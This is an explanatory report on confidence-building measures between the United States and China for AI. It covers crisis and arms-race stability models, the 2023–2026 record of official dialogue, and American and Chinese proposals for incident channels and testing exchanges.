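# Confidence-building measures for US–China AI competition

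## What confidence-building measures are, and where US–China AI talks stand

Confidence-building measures are steps that two rivals take to avoid misreading each other. A government might open a direct line to its rival's capital, announce a missile test before the launch, or promise to keep its ships at a certain distance. These measures do not limit the weapons or technology that either side may own, so rivals who cannot agree on a treaty can often still agree on them. Washington and Moscow tried many of them during the Cold War. The United States and China are now working out which ones would suit artificial intelligence, mostly in unofficial meetings but lately also between their presidents.

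One group of proposals for AI would have each country notify the other of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior causes or threatens serious harm. Other proposals would keep a person in charge of nuclear and other major military decisions, set rules for drones and other autonomous systems, or protect data centers from attack. Others would let each country check how the other uses its computing power, or have the two exchange methods for testing advanced models. The two governments have taken up only parts of this list.

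### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had no direct line. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first offered terms, his long letter took nearly twelve hours to reach American officials in readable form. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded cables to a Western Union bicycle messenger and hoping he would not dawdle on the way back.

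On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a link between Washington and Moscow. It was a teletype circuit, though it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. The circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. The planners wanted text because a written message gives the translator time and leaves both sides with the same words.

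The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft towards it. Soviet warships were shadowing the carriers, and their commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate. The message gave Moscow an innocent explanation while the planes' mission was still under way, but it did not limit what either navy could do. Confidence-building measures can achieve little more than this.

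The Limited Test Ban Treaty shows how arms control differs from confidence-building. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, a few weeks after the hotline memorandum, and it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty made the parties stop something they wanted to keep doing, so each needed a way to catch the others cheating. Negotiations began in 1958 and stalled for years over inspections, and the final text left out underground tests because the parties never agreed on how to check for them. The hotline took only months; neither side gave up anything by installing it, and there was little to inspect.

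As a working test, a step counts as arms control if it caps, bans or cuts a capability. The line is not perfectly sharp. A promise not to attack data centers restrains conduct without limiting anyone's arsenal, so it is a confidence-building measure. A scheme for monitoring computing power uses much the same inspection machinery as an arms treaty, and would become part of one if the parties capped computing power.

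Because these measures are easy to sign, signing them is weak evidence of good intentions. A government that plans to cheat its rival can install a hotline as easily as one that does not, and can use it to lie.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

A measure can steady a rivalry in two separate ways, and people who write about AI and war often run them together.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. The standard illustration uses missiles in fixed silos. Suppose each side has 100 of them, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has nothing left against the 50 surviving missiles, so going first is foolish. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads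 at each of the 100 silos. The attacker then has 80 missiles with 800 warheads left, and the victim has none.

The two sides are exactly equal in both versions, so parity does not help. The difference is the reward for moving first. Each leader can do this arithmetic and knows the other can too. Fear that the other is about to fire then gives even a leader who wants no war a reason to fire. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A hotline helps to the extent that it can correct a false belief that the other side is about to fire, but it leaves the warheads unchanged.

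Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side feels driven to build faster because of what the other has or may be building. The "missile gap" is a nuclear example of its absence. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went ahead with its build-up, partly because of the scare, and ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now behind, spent the rest of the decade catching up.

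Better information might have slowed that race, but Khrushchev had been boasting about his missiles because he had so few, and openness would have revealed this. A side that believes it is weaker often has the same reason to refuse transparency, whatever it thinks about the risk of war.

Crisis stability plays out over hours or days, and arms-race stability over years of budget decisions. A measure can improve one without affecting the other. The US–Soviet hotline opened in August 1963, for example, but the two countries' combined stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

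A step can also improve crisis stability while harming arms-race stability, or the reverse. If a country moves a missile from a silo to a truck that drives around a forest, an attacker can no longer be sure of destroying it. That reduces the reward for striking first and improves crisis stability. But the rival can no longer count the missile either, and planners who cannot count tend to assume the worst and build to match, which harms arms-race stability. Conversely, a government that published the coordinates of every silo would settle arguments about numbers, but it would also show its rival where to strike, which would harm crisis stability.

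### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Only these talks can commit a state, so officials choose their words carefully. Track II talks involve only private experts, such as scholars, retired officers, and sometimes company researchers. Because they can't commit anyone, they are free to propose wording, hear why the other side could never accept it, and try again. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and serving officials, who usually speak for themselves.

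The distinction between Track I and Track II is less clear in practice than the labels suggest. Many of the Chinese participants in Track II meetings come from universities and institutes close to the state, and some of the Americans have just left government or are about to return. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, well before the two governments held any AI talks. The earliest wording of a measure will probably come from meetings like these. But a Track II text shows only what some well-placed people could accept. No government has to endorse it, and the official record consists only of Track I talks.

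### The official record, November 2023 to November 2026

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a commentary on the later restart, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. The two sides issued separate readouts and no joint statement. Washington had come with grievances about misuse of AI, and Beijing with grievances about controls on chip exports.

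In November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the planned second round never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025.

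US–China AI talks resumed at presidential level when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs noted afterwards that the White House had made no formal announcement of its own, and quoted Trump telling Fox News that it was hard to talk of guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

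Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Fudan University reads this as a way to shift the conversation from military rivalry to a threat both governments share. That seems right, but such a protocol deals with third parties, so it is not a confidence-building measure unless it also gives each government information about the other.

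On 24 September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that month's economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry meant the first within the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier.

Xi was by then in Washington for a state visit, from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published the results separately. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese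 and American passages on AI are close to translations of each other, with small differences.

| Point | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The line for incidents | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

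"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text does not use it. This difference could cause trouble in a binding document, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. An official who read the American wording that way might conclude that the document did not cover an accident with an ordinary model. Drafters can avoid the problem by describing the events that a measure covers and letting each side's translators choose the label.

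Both governments say they are building a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The Chinese list uses this phrase as a name for the relationship as a whole, and its other items include tariff cuts, Iran and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. In nuclear theory, strategic stability usually means crisis stability and arms-race stability taken together, but the use of the phrase here is not evidence that the two leaders have agreed on anything about first strikes or arms races.

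Neither passage gives details of the incident channel beyond the agreement to create it. Outside its eight numbered points, the Chinese text also mentions that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That separate memorandum might well matter more than the AI channel for a collision at sea involving a drone.

It is also unclear which part of the Chinese government is in charge of the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new body would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry had led the talks itself. AI now appears to be handled alongside trade, since the Treasury Secretary is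 the most visible American voice and China's Commerce Ministry reported the September session. That gives the AI dialogue regular meetings but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. It is uncertain whether the participants know much about missile warning or military command.

ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent previewed the November meetings in a speech in New York on 10 November. Since May, the dialogue had taken on the added purpose of helping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is nearly the definition of a confidence-building measure. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

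Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged that AI stay under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

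### The November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session, and neither do Bessent's remarks afterwards, as AsiaOne reported them. As of 5 December 2026, no known public record shows that it took place. Officials may have met without announcing it. Washington may also count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Or the session may have been delayed, as the second round was after Geneva.

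Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne lists two trade issues for the meeting, the final form of the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders extended the truce by only two months in September. Neither account lists AI as a topic for Miami. AI may be most likely to appear in the "action plan" for the relationship that, according to Xinhua, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, though the Chinese text gives no date for the plan and does not specify whether it will cover AI.

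## How to tell which kind of stability a measure serves

If officials do write AI into that action plan, they will be choosing among measures that all sound reassuring. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Which belief or payoff does the measure change? (A payoff is what a government gains or loses from an outcome.)
2. Does it act within hours or over years?
3. What would a violator gain?
4. How soon would the other side see the violation?

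A measure affects crisis stability if it changes a leader's estimate, during a crisis, of whether an attack is coming. It affects arms-race stability if it changes what planners expect the rival to have in three years. A measure that changes no belief and no payoff serves neither, even if its wording is friendly. The questions about violators help show whether the measure would last.

Writers on arms control were already treating surprise attack and the arms race as separate problems around 1960, and the political scientist Robert Jervis later explained why they differ in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends partly on two questions about military technology. The first is whether a dollar of defense can offset more or less than a dollar of offense.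 This mostly affects arms races, because if defense is cheaper, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one and the race dies down. The second is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to attack or to wait, which affects what happens in a crisis.

The same weapons can harm arms-race stability while doing little harm to crisis stability. Britain and Germany spent years before 1914 racing to build fleets, but the ships did little to destabilize the crisis that year. The navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected ships in port. Europe's armies, by contrast, rushed forward because each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization.

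The answers also go out of date. Schelling (2005) gave the example of reconnaissance satellites in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960. Whether to welcome them depends on whether they mainly help an attacker find targets or give a defender warning, and new technology could reverse the answer within a year. AI changes at least as fast, so a drafter should expect to repeat the test.

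### A crisis model

The numbers in this model and the next are illustrations and come from no data.

Two governments are in a crisis, and each wonders whether the other is about to strike. If a side waits, it loses 100 if its rival strikes and 0 if it does not. Striking first means losing 60 either way, because it starts a war, though on better terms than if the rival had struck first. A side that puts the chance of attack at *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting, so it strikes when 100*p* is greater than 60, or *p* is above 0.6.

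The model quantifies the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Schelling and Morton Halperin made this danger a main concern of *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They called the advantage of starting a war "the most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons", as quoted in Jervis's 1991 retrospective, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. They also argued that even potential enemies share an interest in reducing that advantage.

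One remedy is to change the belief. Suppose an unexplained drone flight has pushed one side's estimate to 0.65. Its expected loss from waiting is now 65, so it strikes. If the rival explains the flight and the estimate drops to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 30 and the side waits.

But the explanation has to be credible. An attacker would send a reassuring message as surely as an innocent rival would, so the message alone leaves the estimate at 0.65. Suppose instead that the rival lets observers visit the drone unit. An innocent rival would always pass the visit, while an attacker could fake an innocent scene only one time in four. After a clean visit, the estimate falls to (0.65 × 0.25) ÷ (0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35), or about 0.32. A hotline only carries messages, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Schelling therefore wanted Washington and Moscow to settle in advance who would contact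 whom after a false alarm and what proof each could demand, and to keep inspectors within a few hours' travel of where they might be needed.

The other remedy is to change the payoff by protecting what the rival would hit. If protection cuts the loss from 100 to 80, a side strikes only when 80*p* exceeds 60, so the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The side with an estimate of 0.65 now waits, even without new information. This works even if the rival is known to lie or the communication line is down. A side may also have reason to want its rival's forces protected. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack.

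The same reasoning now appears in work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the systems on which AI depends more resilient, to deter conflict without slowing American progress. Data centers are an obvious candidate.

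Jervis objected that calculations of this kind compare striking first with striking second and ignore how well a government expects to do if peace lasts. The model above leaves this out by assigning peace a loss of 0. Suppose a government thinks it is losing the AI race and expects a loss of 30 from peace. The expected loss from waiting is then 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. An explanation that lowered the estimate of *p* from 0.65 to 0.5 would have prevented war in the original version but would not prevent it here. A long race can thus make a crisis more dangerous without any change in the weapons or the communications.

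### A race model

Now suppose the two governments agree not to build a certain AI-enabled weapon. Each year, each side either keeps to this or builds in secret, with these payoffs:

| Yearly payoff to one side | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | 0 |
| It builds | 4 | 2 |

In any single year, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. But both sides do better if both show restraint (3 each) than if both build (2 each). Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the usual solution is to play it repeatedly, so that a side that cheats now does worse later.

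Say the rival discovers the cheating after *t* years, and both sides then build until year *T*, when the contest is settled or the technology has moved on. The cheater gets 4 a year until discovery and 2 a year afterwards:

4*t* + 2(*T* − *t*) = 2*T* + 2*t*

Keeping the agreement throughout yields 3*T*. Restraint pays only if 3*T* is greater than 2*T* + 2*t*, which simplifies to *t* < *T*/2.

If *T* is four years, the rival has to discover cheating in under two years. Restraint yields 12, while cheating yields 10 if the rival discovers it after one year and 14 if the rival discovers it after three. If *T* is one year, the rival has to discover cheating in under six months. A thorough inspection every twelve months could therefore support the four-year agreement but not the one-year agreement. Detection schemes from nuclear treaties may likewise be too slow for AI, even if they would eventually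 catch every violation.

The condition is a minimum because it considers only a side that cheats from the start. A side could also keep the agreement for three years and build secretly in the fourth. If discovery takes a year, it gets 9 + 4 = 13, more than the 12 it would get by complying for all four years. A rival who foresees this has a reason to cheat earlier. It helps if neither side knows which year will be the last, so an agreement with a fixed expiry date is weaker than one that continues until one side withdraws.

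Drafters can also reduce what a violator gains. If building alone were worth 3.5 a year instead of 4, the four-year agreement would survive a detection delay of up to two years and eight months. Penalties have a similar effect. Ikle argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the consequences outweigh the gains. In the model, the only consequence is that the rival starts building again. Ikle also considered how world opinion would react and what the injured country might do beyond restoring its position.

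A government that intends to comply still has to worry that its rival will cheat. If it signs and the rival cheats, it gets 0 a year for the *t* years until it finds out, and 2 a year after that. If it refuses to sign, both sides build and it gets 2 a year for all *T* years. Signing is therefore worthwhile if the government thinks the chance of cheating is below *T*/(*T* + 2*t*). For the four-year agreement, that threshold is two thirds if it would discover cheating after one year, and one third if it would never discover it. Jervis argued more generally that states that can withstand being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. He also suggested dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaved before it risks more.

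Some measures affect a race by correcting beliefs, without any promise of restraint. Schelling imagined two countries that each feel safe until the other has twice as many missiles. A country with 100 missiles whose rival has 120 has no need to build if it knows that number. But if it knows only that the rival might have 300, it needs 150 to feel safe, and the rival may well respond to the extra 50.

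Openness that calms a race can also help an attacker, as with the published silo coordinates. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control: monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. In the two models, an inspection might save the race agreement by cutting *t* from three years to one. If it also showed the rival where to aim, and so cut the cost of striking first from 60 to 50, the crisis threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. A drafter should test every transparency measure against both models.

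Threats may also improve one kind of stability while harming another. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals. A RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), assessed the idea and its analogy with nuclear deterrence. The threat reduces what a state can gain by building alone, so it could improve arms-race stability. But it requires each side to be ready to attack the other's AI projects, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason to act first. That could harm crisis stability, especially when one side thinks the other is close to a breakthrough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance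 and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience looks the most dependable of these in a crisis, since it does not require either side to believe the other.

### What the models leave out

The crisis model assumes that each side would be content if the other left it alone. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes an insecure rival from a greedy one, which wants more than safety. The standard advice is to deter a greedy rival. Reassurance has little effect on a greedy government, because fear was never its reason for striking or building. Slowing a race is not always wise either. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that the dangerous build-ups are those that a state's security did not require. If the threat is real, arming may be the best option, in which case the payoffs of 3 and 2 in the race model should be swapped.

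History also gives some reason to be modest about what crisis stability can achieve. Jervis found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off immediately after it started, and thought that aggression and long spirals of hostility had caused more wars than the fear of surprise attack had. Schelling and Halperin conceded that if fear of all-out war prevents small wars, an agreement that improves crisis stability may make small wars more likely by reducing that fear, though they thought this could be a risk worth taking.

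The race model treats each year's payoff as separate, which may be its worst fault when applied to AI. If this year's lead helps produce a bigger lead next year, a cheater keeps gaining after the rival finds out, and detection has to come much sooner than *T*/2. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US–China race and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. Root sees more hope in shared dangers, such as misuse and the spread of AI to others, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

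Treating each country as a single decision-maker with fixed payoffs leaves out domestic politics. Leaders change, and ministries and armed services want different things. However, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible, and that it affects how intrusive the monitoring is.

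Several firms on each side also develop advanced AI, and they compete with domestic as well as foreign rivals. A government could promise restraint in good faith and still breach the agreement because one company ignored the rules. The other government would struggle to distinguish this from official cheating, and in the race model any discovered violation ends the agreement permanently. The agreement could require the two governments to consult before either resumes building, but this would give a government that really was cheating more time.

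Finally, the two sides in the models are identical, whereas real governments may not know who is ahead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A government that believes it is behind may see mutual restraint as a way of preserving its rival's lead. If it values restraint at less than 2 a year, the agreement won't be worth keeping, however quickly violations are detected. It may also suspect that the rival proposed the measure to preserve that lead, and there is some historical basis for this suspicion. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, stability and disarmament among the aims of arms control, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

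## Choosing what to propose

Proposals for US–China talks on AI range from regular meetings of technical experts to agreed limits on how the technology develops. The more a proposal requires of a government that thinks it is behind, the more reason that government has to suspect its rival's motives. Partly for this reason, many of the Americans who have written about the new dialogue want to begin with something small.

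### How much to ask for

One of the more modest proposals, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), is for specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and make them safer. They would start with the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two governments would not trade concessions. They might also commit to contacting each other about urgent events between meetings.

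Their model is the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, each government had its own reasons for keeping people in control of these weapons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such statements are therefore easy to obtain, but if both governments were going to follow the policy anyway, announcing it matters only to the extent that each had doubted that the other would follow it.

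Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, and talks would help both do so better. Sheehan would even share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. American officials can't simply trust a Chinese official's statement that Beijing takes a danger seriously, but a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has really thought about it, because expertise is hard to fake. Even so, a government can understand a risk and still take it.

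Even technical exchange has critics. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a US–China channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. To address this risk, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes involving the AI companies and keeping some details off limits, such as the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", which could include discussing incidents that are already public.

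Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks the dialogue could go further and set up a crisis management mechanism, with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too much for the next phase. Triolo's mechanism would do more for crisis stability than their plan, because a leader who knows which actions the rival would treat as an attack is less likely to order one by mistake. But the list mixes the actions of governments with those of criminals, and a red line for a government makes little sense if nobody can tell who crossed it.

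Agreed constraints on AI development are more ambitious still. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at President Biden's National Security Council, would leave them until much later in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, although MacCarthy and Schonander cite McGuire as wanting the dialogue to aim for them. McGuire thinks China would neither accept nor obey meaningful limits now, so the United States should hold a narrow safety dialogue while tightening export controls to extend its lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire expects that Beijing would then be frightened enough to accept limits on its own systems in exchange for limits on American ones. McGuire rejects the alternatives of letting China catch up and hoping for the best, or waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis.

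This plan assumes that falling further behind makes a government readier to bargain. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the dialogue for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, sees the opposite in China's nuclear policy, where Beijing appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists say arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, which also counts against this assumption. When an American visitor praised US–Soviet nuclear coordination, a counterpart in Beijing replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to a column in Townhall.

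The American lead has also been shrinking. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October 2026 that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The plan requires a lead that grows for long enough to change Beijing's mind. McGuire could reply that the controls still have loopholes, but nobody has shown that tighter controls would produce such a lead.

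Some proposals go further than McGuire's. Kimmel describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see such deals as covert containment.

### The case against signing anything

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks but opposes any formal agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that signed limits favor the party that cheats. Five powers limited their battleship tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without those limits, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

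Neither case is as clear as R Street suggests. Congress did not authorize building the American fleet up to its treaty limits until 1934, so thrift also limited the navy. The Soviet biological weapons program was dangerous, but President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, so the United States gave up little by signing it.

The objection is strongest when a limit requires a government to give up a valuable capability and cheating is hard to detect. Whether this applies to limits on AI depends on how well each side can monitor the other's computing power. The objection is weak against an incident channel or an exchange of test methods, because a government that joins one gives up no capability. R Street itself recommends crisis management channels.

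Kimmel reports a related worry among China hawks that long negotiations help whichever side benefits from delay. Either government might want a dialogue only to look responsible or to delay stricter measures. One safeguard is to keep developing domestic rules and defenses during the talks, as Sheehan's parallel approach would do.

### What Chinese experts ask for

Beijing has published no clear agenda for the dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, admits this and says it has left Washington to shape much of the discussion. The nearest substitute is the work of Chinese scholars, whose views are not official policy.

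Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. Her list has three parts:

- **Misuse by non-state actors.** The governments could identify critical infrastructure that deserves protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.
- **Malfunctions.** A joint working group could compare methods for testing models, reporting incidents and deciding when to release a model.
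- **Wider social effects.** The two countries could discuss child protection, jobs and education.

Xiao thinks the social topics may be the easiest place to show goodwill. But they would do nothing for crisis or arms-race stability. For emergencies, she would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao concentrates on nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he proposes bringing Britain, France and Russia into the understanding on human control, and possibly extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. On other military subjects, he would deepen existing principles before starting substantive talks.

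Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets more explicit conditions. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 digest by the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI, Cai wants exchanges to be reciprocal, limited to serious risks and open to the Global South. On Cai's terms, China would exchange incident reports and test methods but would not accept being "folded passively" into a framework that the United States alone designed. Cai also argues that security should not become a pretext for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.

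Xiao adds that neither government should impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Researchers should also be able to meet safely, in third countries if necessary, without fearing that attending will make later travel harder.

These lists cover much the same topics as the American ones, but Chinese writers worry more about what safety talks might be used to justify. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment, according to a column in Jewish World Review. An exchange in which only American tests counted would confirm that fear, even if the tests were good.

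### The Track II dialogues

Many of these ideas have been discussed for years in unofficial talks. Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The one between Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Its most distinctive product is a series of reports on terminology, three from each side. Xiao and Sun's recommendations draw on those meetings, but they are personal views and do not bind the American participants.

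The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American organization, and the Green Fund, a Chinese one, run a dialogue on the digital economy that has produced an agreed text. Former officials, academics and industry experts met in Beijing for the eighth round in October 2025. In the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), they recommended that neither country conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They also called for talks on making test methods compatible, which they considered more realistic than uniform standards, and for a separate dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts on the risk of losing control of AI.

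The same document recommends permits for chips whose uses have no national security implications. This gives each side something it likes, which helps a private group reach consensus. But a government can adopt only the parts it wants, and the consensus on data centers may not hold without the part about chips.

Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for coordinated global action on AI risks in their Ditchley statement, and a later statement from Beijing set red lines that included autonomous replication and deceiving regulators, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues noted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Red lines like these still leave much to define. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, proposes testing frontier models against three red lines, but leaves the two countries' safety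 bodies to settle what counts as "help" with a weapon or an "autonomous" cyberattack, which governments would probably find the hardest part.

The number of dialogues is weak evidence of how much the governments could agree on, because people who think such talks are pointless or dangerous are unlikely to spend several days a year attending them.

### Two attempts to measure common ground

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agreement between the two countries in documents each had written for its own purposes. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two of the researchers independently rated how much the countries overlapped on each topic, then settled disagreements by discussion.

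| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

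The two countries agree most about ordinary product safety, which has little to do with war. They often used similar words for different concerns about dangerous capabilities. One Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same group as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much AI would add to a weapon-maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offered.

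The documents mostly concern what each government asks of its own companies, so their weak overlap on disclosure and computing power does not rule out agreement on incident notification or verification. Two governments with different domestic rules can still agree to notify each other of an accident.

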